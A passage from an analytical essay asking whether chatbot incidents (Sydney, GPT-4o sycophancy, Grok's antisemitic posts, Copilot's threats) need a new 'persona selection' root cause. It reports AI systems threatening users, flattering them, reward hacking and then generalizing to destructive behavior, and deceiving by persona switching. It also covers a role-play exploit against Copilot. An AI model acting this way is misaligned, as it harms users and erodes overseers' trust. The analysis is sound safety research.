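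The second root fits better where the harm builds up slowly. Amodei and colleagues give the example of training a system on how happy a user would be after spending "a few hours looking at the result in detail". That takes too long to check in training, so a quicker check is substituted, which is whether the user seems happy at first sight. Roose's conversation with Bing lasted two hours, longer than a first impression covers. A chatbot that gradually becomes someone's devoted companion, or encourages a delusion a little more with each reply, could pass the quicker check for weeks.

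Even patient raters might miss this kind of harm. Ouyang and colleagues initially asked their contractors whether an output was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

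## Is it distribution shift or faulty learning?

If Microsoft had the means to check Bing's replies, the fault may lie in the model's training data. The taxonomy's third root cause covers systems that have the right objective but cause harm because of problems such as "insufficient or poorly curated training data". This seems to fit Bing Chat well. If Gwern was right that its model had little or no RLHF, it was trained on few corrections of its own mistakes.

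Users also wrote things that Sydney's builders hadn't prepared it for. Parakhin tweeted that his team had only recently discovered the drift in long conversations. He also wrote that Microsoft had the model attack itself in testing, but that it was less creative than real users and "very nice by default". The test chats were therefore milder than some chats after launch, which is a clear distribution shift.

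Distribution shift can explain even the threat to von Hagen, which came too early in the chat for its length to matter. The sample dialogues probably didn't include a user who had tweeted the chatbot's secret rules. Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent trained on the wrong distribution "may badly misunderstand its situation". A chatbot that treats a student's tweets as a threat to its safety looks like a good example.

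### How one odd reply leads to others

A chatbot's replies become part of its own input, so a small shift can grow. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's actions, described this problem long before Bing Chat. If a self-driving car drifts toward the edge of the road, it sees a view that rarely appears in recordings of good drivers. It then steers worse, which takes its view even further from those recordings.

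Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard result, which two of them had proved earlier. Suppose a learner imitating an expert errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the expert encounters. Over $T$ steps, its expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to $T^2\varepsilon$ rather than $T\varepsilon$, because one mistake can take it into situations the expert never encountered, where its error rate may be much higher.

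*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the arithmetic. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If the learner is lost from then on, it gets the remaining $T-t+1$ steps wrong, counting the first mistake. The expected number of bad steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1).$$

Suppose a chatbot has a 1 percent chance of going wrong on each reply. The table compares isolated mistakes with mistakes from which the chatbot never recovers.

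| Replies in the chat | Bad replies if mistakes are isolated | Bad replies if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 |

In the last column, a chat four times as long has about 13 times as many bad replies. Splitting one chat of 20 replies into four chats of five would cut the expected number from 2.0 to 0.6 without changing the model. Compounding error is therefore a good reason for Microsoft's cap on turns.

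A chatbot that never recovers is the worst case, though. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step in a model's correct written reasoning and had the model continue from there. The model reached a wrong answer only 28 percent of the time, and otherwise bypassed or corrected the error. If a chatbot had a 72 percent chance of recovering at each reply, the chat of 20 replies would contain only about 0.27 bad ones on average. Gwern thought Bing's errors piled up, while ChatGPT tended to return to normal.

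Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert shows what to do in the situations the learner gets into, and the developer adds those answers to the training data and repeats the process. It works best if the expert can recover from a mistake in a few steps, as a polite person often can by apologizing. For a chatbot, DAgger would mean leaving the chatbot's insult in the transcript and having a person write what it should say next. Developers who continue each conversation from the better of two answers do the opposite, because they drop the insult from the transcript.

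### Compounding error or faithful continuation?

Compounding error belongs under the third root if better learning would remove it, and theory suggests that it would. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats pretraining as a kind of imitation learning. According to the paper, the compounding seen in practice probably comes from problems with the model's design, data or optimization rather than from a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

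*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how a model's error over whole passages depends on whether it can represent the true distribution of text. If it can, the error shrinks with more data, however long the passages are. Otherwise, next-token prediction may pick a version of the model whose error grows with passage length, even when a much better version is available. The second case closely matches the 2016 wording, which includes "an insufficiently expressive model" in the third root cause.

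But a bad reply can lead to another without any failure of learning. In the earlier example with two characters, even an ideal predictor became more likely to produce hostile replies after one insult, and more data would not change that.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that helps separate these explanations. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. To test how a model's past mistakes affected it, they rewrote its earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100.

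Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after 100 turns with a clean history, so long contexts alone were no longer much of a problem for them. They still did worse when the history contained errors. If the cause were insufficient model size, larger models should have handled both long contexts and earlier errors better. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model treats its own record as an example of how to continue, and they compare the result to drift toward a personality that makes errors. This explanation is closer to faithful continuation of the context than to failure on unfamiliar inputs.

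### Which distribution shifted?

In the 2016 paper's notation, a model trains on one distribution, $p_0$, and is used on another, $p^*$. Bing's model had trained on at least two very different collections of text, including pretraining text and sample dialogues with an assistant. A hostile chat would have been unusual among the sample dialogues, but pretraining text is full of quarrels. Whether the input was unfamiliar therefore depends on which collection counts as $p_0$.

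The choice affects the remedy. Amodei and colleagues discuss a common assumption called covariate shift, under which the inputs $x$ change but the right output $y$ for each input does not:

$$p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x).$$

A developer can then correct for the shift by giving each training example a weight of $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. If quarrels make up one in 1,000 training texts but one in 100 real chats, each quarrel in the training data gets a weight of ten.

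Giving more weight to web text that resembles users' arguments with Bing would make Bing worse, because the model would learn even more thoroughly how people quarrel. Weighting assumes that the right reply to an input is the same in training and in use. That assumption fails here because, although accusations are familiar from the training data, a common reply to one on a forum is another accusation, while an assistant should stay polite. Weighting could help only if the training data also included sample dialogues in which the assistant handles quarrels well.

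A defender of the distribution-shift explanation can reasonably reply that Bing's input was new. It was a quarrel between a user and an AI search assistant, with hidden instructions at the top, and hardly any text like that existed before 2023. The pretraining text had quarrels between people, and the sample dialogues presumably had mostly calm chats with an assistant, so the model had to extrapolate from one or the other.

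This answer preserves the claim that a shift occurred, but it doesn't explain why the model extrapolated from the quarrels. It also makes the shift harder to detect. Amodei and colleagues want systems to detect unfamiliar inputs and respond cautiously, for instance by asking a person. A detector built on pretraining text would not flag an angry exchange as unusual, so it would have to learn what is normal for an assistant.

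### Failures that keep their abilities

We can predict from distribution shift that something may go wrong, but not what. In the 2016 paper, a speech recognizer trained on clean recordings makes confident mistakes on noisy ones, and a cleaning robot that has never seen a pet tries to wash it with soap. Such errors need not have anything in common, whereas Bing's errors in the *Avatar* quarrel all suited one sort of character. The toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o is further evidence that bad traits can occur together.

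Some distribution-shift failures are more orderly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training, running right had earned the same reward as getting the coin.

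In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In a capability failure, the agent would get stuck or die. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the agent earn little reward and that its behavior be more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following an unoptimized routine.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to any learning system and described it as part of the wider problem of distribution shift. In one experiment, an agent collected apples in a small grid world while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained the agent in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, and tested it in episodes of 200. In the longer episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of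 apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps learned to stop collecting shields once the monsters were gone.

This closely parallels the case of a chatbot trained on short, calm dialogues. A character who is always polite and one who is polite until someone provokes it would write nearly the same replies in training and would differ only in a quarrel.

Goal misgeneralization can also occur in a language model without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. Gopher then replied "What's 6?" when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

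### Is Sydney an example?

Shah and colleagues count a case as an example only if the system behaves well in training but badly in use, remains clearly capable, and behaves badly in a way that serves some identifiable goal.

Bing kept its abilities, since it could still search the web and write fluently when it threatened von Hagen. It is less certain that it behaved well in training, because nobody outside the companies knows what that training rewarded. Shah and colleagues faced the same problem with InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. InstructGPT may have learned a goal of being informative that carried over to harmful questions. But the contractors had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward itself was at fault. Similarly, if the training included the edge that Parakhin's team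 wanted, some of Bing's rudeness may have scored well.

The condition about goals is the most difficult. Bing's threat to von Hagen does suggest a goal: protecting the rules it ranked above not harming him. In ordinary chats, keeping the rules secret rarely conflicts with being harmless, so a model could learn to favor the rules without anyone noticing. The two conflicted when a user published the rules.

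However, *Bing's threats are a warning shot* quotes another reply, "I'm tired of being limited by my rules." A goal of protecting the rules can't explain that reply, the quarrel about the year, or the declaration of love to Roose. Shah and colleagues allow a system to have different goals in different environments, so a defender of this explanation could assign a separate goal to each chat, but then the goals would no longer predict anything.

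It is hard to tell what a system has learned, even in simpler cases. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) says there is currently no way to show conclusively that a supposed example of goal misgeneralization involves a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Sydney's threat to von Hagen is a plausible case, but its behavior as a whole fits the definition poorly.

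### What a persona adds

The concept of goal misgeneralization doesn't specify which goal a system will learn. Shah and colleagues say their account shows only that the system could learn either the intended goal or an unintended one. Which it learns, they say, depends on the learning method's biases. Langosco and colleagues expect systems to favor goals that are easier to learn. In one of their mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.

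For language models, the characters in pretraining text are a plausible source of such a bias. In that text, people who are polite until somebody insults them are more common than people who stay polite through any amount of abuse. If post-training doesn't distinguish between these characters, the model may well take on the more common one. The persona account also predicts side effects. A character who resents criticism may hold grudges and accuse people of lying, even though nobody trained the model to do either.

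Personas can also change during a chat, as when Bing sounded like a search engine again after running a search. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, kept the same habit wherever the coin was.

The accounts are compatible, and they suggest similar remedies. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. Similarly, including a small share of dialogues in which the assistant stays calm under attack might rule out a character who is polite only until provoked. Shah and colleagues point out that it is difficult to anticipate all the variety a system will need. Making the model more capable is no substitute for that variety. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that improvements which usually help a system generalize may only make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

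### Would perfect beliefs have helped?

The test for the third root is whether the system would have behaved correctly with "perfect beliefs". The cleaning robot fairly clearly would have, because it would leave the cat alone if it knew what soap and water do to a frightened cat. For a chatbot, the relevant belief is presumably about which character the developer intended it to play.

Bing's hidden instructions contained some of that information, and the model could paraphrase them closely. But a model can repeat instructions without being able to identify which replies would violate them.

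The evidence about errors of fact is better. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly, with further false claims to support the wrong answers. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67 percent of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87 percent. The *Avatar* quarrel looks similar, since Bing gave the correct date shortly before insisting on the wrong year.

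Telling a model about an error isn't always enough either. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models wrong draft solutions to problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. With one wrong draft in the context, the open model GPT-OSS-20B's score on a set of competition problems fell from 52 to 18 percent. In further tests, the researchers stated in the prompt that the draft was wrong, and performance still dropped substantially on most tasks. On a number puzzle, the new solutions also resembled the rejected draft in structure.

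Confidence gives a model limited protection against earlier mistakes in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt each problem 50 times, with and without such mistakes. For the small model Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between its accuracy in the two conditions was 0.30 after two mistakes and about zero after ten, by which point its accuracy on a problem without mistakes no longer predicted its accuracy with them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation after two mistakes was 0.73.

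Some models do make good use of what they know. On the competition problems that GPT-OSS-20B failed, GPT-5 scored 88.8 percent without the wrong draft and 88.1 percent with it. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at the task, or that the models worked out each answer without referring to the earlier ones. These results all come from sums and puzzles, so they are only indirect evidence about hostile characters.

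The test is also ambiguous, because "perfect beliefs" could be about which character the developer intended or about which character is speaking in the transcript so far, and the two can differ. If they are about the speaker, perfect beliefs can make the next reply worse. In the earlier example, one insult raised the hostile chatbot's weight to 75 percent and the chance of another insult to 23 percent. If the speaker really is the hostile chatbot, perfect beliefs would raise those figures to 100 percent and 30 percent.

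Whether the Assistant is speaking depends on what the model writes. Training can make the model continue as the Assistant after a lapse, which changes its behavior without necessarily correcting any mistake about the world. This weakens a possible defense, that a model with perfect beliefs would treat the Assistant as the speaker whatever the transcript contains, and would therefore give an insult a 0.1 percent chance.

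It also matters whether we are discussing the beliefs of the character or those of the network that writes it. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute beliefs to the character, but are more cautious about attributing them to the network. Sydney's belief that von Hagen was dangerous was false, but the network could still have predicted quite accurately what a character with that belief would say.

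To test whether ignorance causes hostile replies, researchers could copy conversations up to the point just before a hostile reply and ask the model which of several replies the developer would want. If ignorance is the cause, the model should mostly choose wrongly. If it usually chooses correctly but still writes the hostile reply, the episode fails the perfect-beliefs test, even if better training data would have prevented it.

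## Does persona selection need a root of its own?

Each of the three roots explains part of what Bing Chat did, but only after someone decides which objective, which training distribution or whose beliefs the test is about. A fourth root for persona selection would be useful if it made those decisions unnecessary, but much less useful if it only named the behavior that the other three don't explain.

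### Four requirements

The 2016 paper sorts accidents by where in the process things went wrong, and its tests imagine repairing one thing at a time. A new root should meet the same standard, which comes to four requirements:

1. Faults enter at a point that the other roots don't cover.
2. The harm changes when that point changes and everything else stays the same.
3. The root predicts something that the other roots don't.
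4. The root has a remedy of its own.

A wrong objective meets all four criteria. The fault enters when the designer writes the reward, and changing the reward changes the behavior even if the learning method stays the same. If the objective is wrong, the harmful behavior should score well, which we would not expect if the cause were a shortage of training data. The remedy is to rewrite the reward.

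### The inherited stock of characters

The best candidate for a fourth point of entry is the set of personas a model learns to write as in pretraining, along with how readily it writes as each. This set exists before anyone writes a reward for the assistant. Nobody designed most of it, since it reflects whoever happened to write on the web.

In the Bayesian version of the persona account, the odds that a chatbot is writing as a hostile character rather than as the Assistant are a product of three factors:

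$$\text{final odds} = \text{odds after pretraining} \times \text{effect of post-training} \times \text{effect of the context}.$$

The proposed root is the odds after pretraining. Suppose these are 1 to 10, post-training divides them by 1,000, and an angry conversation multiplies them by 100. The final odds are then 1 to 100. If the developer filters the pretraining text so that the odds start at 1 to 100 instead, they end at 1 to 1,000.

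In real training, a worse start doesn't always lead to a worse model. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI came out of post-training slightly better than the ordinary one.

Some behavior is hard to trace to anything except the stock of characters a model learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and they wrote the start of its private reasoning, which mentioned a secret goal it should not reveal. The model continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips. This is a standard example in stories about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged it. The result is good evidence of where the model got its material, but because the researchers had already introduced a secret goal, it does little to show that the model would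 have produced a villain unprompted.

The second requirement has the best support, because Tice and colleagues greatly changed the share of bad choices by varying only the text about AI. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Evidently, a description of a character can change behavior without reward or demonstration.

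For the third requirement, Marks and colleagues offer a prediction about secrecy, which caused much trouble at Bing. A developer who wants a chatbot to protect its hidden instructions can train it to say either that it doesn't know them or that it can't share them. Both answers keep the secret, so an objective that only counted leaks would score them equally. On the persona account, the first answer is also evidence that the Assistant lies, so training on it should make the model more likely to lie about other things.

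That is still a prediction, and much of the other evidence for personas consists of explanations after the fact. If training on insecure code had left models harmless in every other way, a believer in personas could have pointed out that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better. In the experiment with archaic bird names, the opposite result would have been harder to explain, since few living people use those names.

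Marks and colleagues want developers to improve the stock of AI characters a model can draw on by writing stories in which AI systems behave admirably and adding them to the training text. They think this matters most for traits that fictional characters rarely have, such as comfort with being switched off or working with many copies of oneself. Someone who blamed a failure on the wrong reward, or on raters seeing too few conversations, would have no reason to try this.

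### Two authors of the 2016 paper on personas

Olah and Dario Amodei, who both cowrote the 2016 paper, now use personas to explain what models do. Olah coauthored the persona selection model. Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on the dangers of AI on January 26, 2026. The next day, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

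In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei uses personas to answer the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. That argument assumes that a model pursues one goal and works out how to reach it. Amodei replies that models inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations from pretraining, and that post-training seems to select among these more than it creates a new goal. He adds that power-seeking could also come from a persona, since a model might take on the personality of someone who enjoys being an "evil mastermind".

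His most relevant example starts with reward hacking, one of the five problems in the 2016 paper. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated and then, in Amodei's words, decided that it must be a "bad person" and took up other destructive behavior. Anthropic solved this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because that would help the company understand its environments. The experiment used real production environments, whose flaws explain the cheating but not why other bad behavior came with it or why permission to cheat stopped that behavior.

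The underlying theory is that the mechanisms driving Claude first arose as ways to simulate characters. In a footnote, Amodei calls this a hypothesis and writes that Anthropic's researchers are working on ways to test it. He and Olah work at the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. Explaining behavior with personas doesn't require a fourth root, because a persona can be part of the explanation wherever the fault arose.

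### Is the stock just training data?

A skeptic can argue that persona selection doesn't need its own root, because pretraining text is training data and the third root already covers data that is "poorly curated". Tice and colleagues also made their model behave better by curating its data.

The wording favors the skeptic, but whether data is "poorly curated" depends on what it is used for. Vindictive characters are not a flaw in a text predictor's training data, because a predictor trained without quarrels will predict them badly. The text is poor only as preparation for a later job, whereas in the 2016 paper's examples the designer collects data for the job at hand.

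This difference is real, but it could justify adding a problem under the third root as easily as adding a fourth root. The 2016 scheme groups five research problems under three roots. The third root already covers both safe exploration and distribution shift, which have quite different remedies. Inherited characters could join them as a sixth problem.

### A mechanism or a root?

A persona may also be the way a fault spreads rather than its source. In the insecure-code experiments, the fault came from the code, and the toxic persona spread it to other subjects. On this view, a persona could spread a fault from any of the three roots.

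The formula partly answers the question. Selection is a mechanism, the multiplication, and the stock is one of the factors it multiplies. But it is hard to blame the factors separately. Suppose a company skips post-training, so that the odds of a hostile character in an angry conversation are 10 to 1. Adding post-training would reduce them to 1 to 100. Filtering the pretraining text so heavily that the odds started at 1 to 10,000 would have the same effect. Either repair would have prevented most of the harm, so both points pass the test.

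People usually settle such cases by asking which factor was unusual. A fire needs oxygen, but investigators look for the faulty heater. Every company that trains a model on web text gets hostile characters too, and most chatbots rarely threaten anyone, so in most accidents those characters are more like the oxygen. For Sydney, the unusual factor was probably the post-training, if Gwern was right about it.

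A flaw can be dangerous even if every AI system shares it. Amodei notes that all AI systems may derive from a very small number of base models. If so, a bad character in one base model could appear in many companies' products, and comparing those products wouldn't reveal it.

The mechanism is in dispute. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful training weakens a model's ability to tell characters apart. If so, some of the damage has little to do with which character the model selects.

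### Was haste the real cause?

Many people who followed the Bing story will think this analysis misses the obvious explanation, that Microsoft was in a hurry. Some suspect the same of later incidents. The chatbot Grok posted praise of Hitler in July 2025. Futurism relays a claim from a person who had worked closely with Grok's models that the version released on the social network X lacked some basic controls that developers usually add after pretraining.

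Haste explains why a fault reached the public, but not what the fault was. A rushed chatbot could just as well leak private data or refuse every question, so haste fails the third requirement. Haste also causes accidents through the other roots. A company in a hurry writes a careless reward, checks too few replies or gathers too little data, so a separate root for haste would count each of those faults twice.

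Haste may still be the most useful cause for a regulator to know about, because a rule can delay a release but can't easily specify a reward model. However, haste is part of how a company makes decisions, while the 2016 scheme classifies accidents by where the fault is in the system the company builds.

### Everything inherited, or only characters?

Models inherit much more than characters from pretraining. Codex learned to continue buggy code with more bugs, and nearly every model has picked up some false beliefs. Amodei lists several ways a powerful model could go wrong because of what it has read. It might rebel because it has read stories about AI rebelling, take a moral idea so far that it justifies killing people, or conclude that it is in a video game that it wins by defeating everyone else. The first of these could well involve a character, but the other two look more like mistaken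 beliefs.

A root limited to characters would also struggle to include failures that come from plots, although the model learned plots and characters from the same books. Marks and colleagues consider a model that places the Assistant in a story like *Breaking Bad*, where the Assistant is genuinely helpful at first and later becomes corrupt. The corruption comes from the kind of story the model is writing, not from a plan or hidden trait of the Assistant. Nardo's trusted characters who turn out to be evil are a related case.

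A wider root for everything a model inherits from human writing would therefore have a clearer boundary, but it would be too broad, as is blaming the text-prediction objective for every fault in that writing. The faults it covered would also have no common remedy, since stories about admirable AI systems won't stop a model from making off-by-one errors in loops. A narrower root limited to characters is more useful to someone looking for a fix, because a character's traits tend to change together and researchers can find signs of them inside the network.

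The 2016 scheme has two levels, which makes a compromise possible. Inheritance from pretraining could be the root, with characters as one problem under it and copied bugs as another. That root would meet the first requirement better than characters alone do, but it would meet the third less well, because knowing that something came from pretraining helps us predict very little.

### What if reinforcement learning makes personas matter less?

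A classification should also outlast the systems that prompted it. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* describes supervised fine-tuning as a choice among characters, in which good examples make a rude character called Larry less likely to appear without erasing him. It then questions whether reinforcement learning works the same way. Marks and colleagues point out that networks starting from random parameters have reached superhuman skill at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, with no human games to learn from. Any goals these networks have can't have come from characters in human writing.

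They describe a range of views about how much of a chatbot's behavior personas explain.

| View | Where the chatbot's goals are | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only in the personas | Yes |
| Router | In the personas and, to a limited extent, in whatever switches between them | Not always |
| Shoggoth | In the network itself | No |

On the operating-system view, the network simulates the Assistant as a computer runs a program, and has no aims of its own. On the shoggoth view, the network is like an alien wearing the Assistant as a mask. It plays the Assistant for its own inscrutable reasons and could stop.

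The router view lies in between. If a company rewards a model for keeping users engaged, the model might learn to search among its personas for one that holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if no persona cared about it. Marks and colleagues expect such a router to be fairly simple, with aims developers could predict from the training.

Their other example shows how a router could deceive. Suppose pretraining has taught a model to write as Alice, who knows about events through 2025, and as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer knowledgeably in general but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to write as a version of Alice who lies, or it might write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the user wrongly concludes that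 the model doesn't know, even though neither character has lied, because Bob really doesn't know and Alice never gets the question.

This example is a problem for a fourth root based on characters. Both characters are honest, so improving them wouldn't help. The fault belongs under the first root because the developers rewarded a false denial.

Nobody knows which view is right, but some experiments are evidence against the extreme ones. In one, Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers (a probability problem about dice) and one it avoids (a script for poisoning a city's water). They stopped the message just before the result and let the model continue the user's words. It wrote "heads", which meant the dice problem, 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Over many variations, its base model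 typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

The trained model's preferences had therefore spread beyond the Assistant's lines, which wouldn't happen if the network were a pure text predictor. The reason is less clear. The network might have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits might have spread to the other characters. However, Claude models usually continue text outside a chat much as base models do, with no sign of a hidden agent pursuing a plan.

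There is also reason to expect training to keep using personas, since a model that can already simulate people with goals has most of what it needs to act as an assistant. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals instead of inventing new ones. The evidence on how much post-training adds is mixed. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while in another, small models appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

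Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but Marks and colleagues have the intuition that personas did not become a worse guide to behavior that year. They think further growth could change this. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that personas explain emergent misalignment but is pessimistic about relying on them once AI is superintelligent. A plausible reason for this pessimism is that training may favor new machinery over human characters if it rewards reasoning that no human in the pretraining text could have produced.

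Even so, this objection is more a reason to limit the scope of a fourth root than to reject it. Safe exploration concerns only systems that learn by trying things out, yet the 2016 paper includes it. A root for inherited characters could likewise apply only to chatbots that draw on such characters.

### GPT-4o's flattery

Three incidents since Sydney can be used to check these arguments. In each, a chatbot took on a manner that its developer disowned, and the developer explained why it had happened.

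On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also fueled users' anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the damage and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

OpenAI traced the problem to the reward. Among other changes, the update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the user ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favor agreement. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first post, which said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

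This fits the first root closely because the flattery scored well. It also partly fits the second, since quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings stood in for a judgment about how the conversations affected people over time. The difficulty of getting that judgment wasn't the whole problem, however. Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway because users in a small trial had liked it.

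OpenAI wanted the Assistant to be supportive, and in this incident it was too supportive. Willison (2025) called this "an AI personality bug", a fair description in everyday language, but the personality was still the Assistant's. A persona might explain why the model encouraged anger and impulsive decisions as well as flattering users. The reward explains this about as well, because users may approve of all three, so a fourth root for persona selection adds very little.

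### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames, and called itself MechaHitler, a name from the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI experimented with the prompt and traced the behavior to instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post being answered, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these instructions made Grok reinforce whatever views users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

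xAI's tests are the closest thing to a controlled experiment in any of the three incidents, although the statement as quoted gives no figures. They suggest that the fault came in with the instructions. None of the three roots has an obvious place for this, because the update changed neither the training objective nor what the model had learned. It falls under the closing phrase of the 2016 paper's definition, about other implementation errors. A root in pretraining doesn't fit either. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* makes the relevant point that training data wouldn't explain such a change after a single update.

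Musk then gave an explanation that sounds much more like the fourth root. He wrote in a July 12 post, which Maginative (2025) reproduces, that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next foundation model to be much better. The former colleague in Futurism's report disagreed and thought the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies.

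Both explanations could be partly right. The instructions asked for an outspoken human voice that matched its surroundings, and the stock may have determined what that voice was like in a thread full of extremists. In the formula, the context changed, and the first factor influenced which character gained from the change. Some of the edginess was also deliberate. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI had told Grok in its public instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Parakhin had similarly wanted a chatbot that was slightly on edge.

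Grok 4, which xAI launched days later, picked up a character from search results. Willison quotes the company's explanation that Grok 4 had no surname, so when asked for one, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. Gwern had suspected the same loop at Bing, and here the developer confirmed it. xAI dealt with the problem by changing the prompt.

### Copilot's threats

In February 2024, users of Microsoft's Copilot posted replies in which the chatbot demanded worship or told people it did not care about them. Some users had done more than others to prompt these replies.

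*Microsoft Copilot has alternate 'god-like' persona* reproduces a prompt in which the user complains about Copilot's new name, SupremacyAGI, and about a legal duty to worship it. Copilot played along. Microsoft called this "an exploit, not a feature", and that seems right, because the prompt, though phrased as a complaint, is a request to role-play the tyrant it describes.

The other replies are harder to dismiss. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes a user who claimed to have PTSD and asked Copilot to avoid emojis because they would cause extreme pain. Copilot used one and apologized, then used emojis three more times and wrote, "I don't care if you live or die." Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked whether he should end his life. Copilot told him he had a lot to live for, then reversed itself within the same reply and ended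 with a devil emoji.

Microsoft said this behavior was limited to a few prompts that people had written to get around its safety systems. Fraser denied using any trick. The emoji request does look like a test of whether Copilot would comply, but that is different from asking it to be cruel.

The persona account explains the emoji exchange especially well. The first emoji may have been a simple lapse. Once the transcript showed a speaker repeatedly hurting someone who had begged it to stop, a cruel character fit the text better than a careless one, just as one insult made the hostile chatbot more likely in the earlier example. This explanation is an inference, since Microsoft published no tests, and it concerns how a character was selected more than where the available characters came from.

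Microsoft responded as though attacks had caused the replies. The following month, Fortune (2024) reported on new defenses that detect and block suspicious inputs. It listed repeated questions and descriptions of role-playing among the signs of an attack. Such a filter might catch the SupremacyAGI prompt, but it is less likely to help someone like Fraser, and blocking people who ask about suicide could itself cause harm.

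### Would four roots sort them better than three?

The table separates the Copilot cases, because a single verdict would hide the difference between them.

| Incident | Where the developer put the fault | What inherited characters help explain | Place among the three roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Reward signals | Very little | Wrong objective, partly costly checking |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Old instructions (Musk also blamed the foundation model) | Why the instructions led to a Nazi character | None; an implementation error |
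| Copilot as SupremacyAGI | Users' prompts | Why the prompt worked | None; abuse |
| Copilot's cruelty to other users | Users' prompts, which Fraser disputed | Why one cruel line led to more | Faulty learning, weakly |

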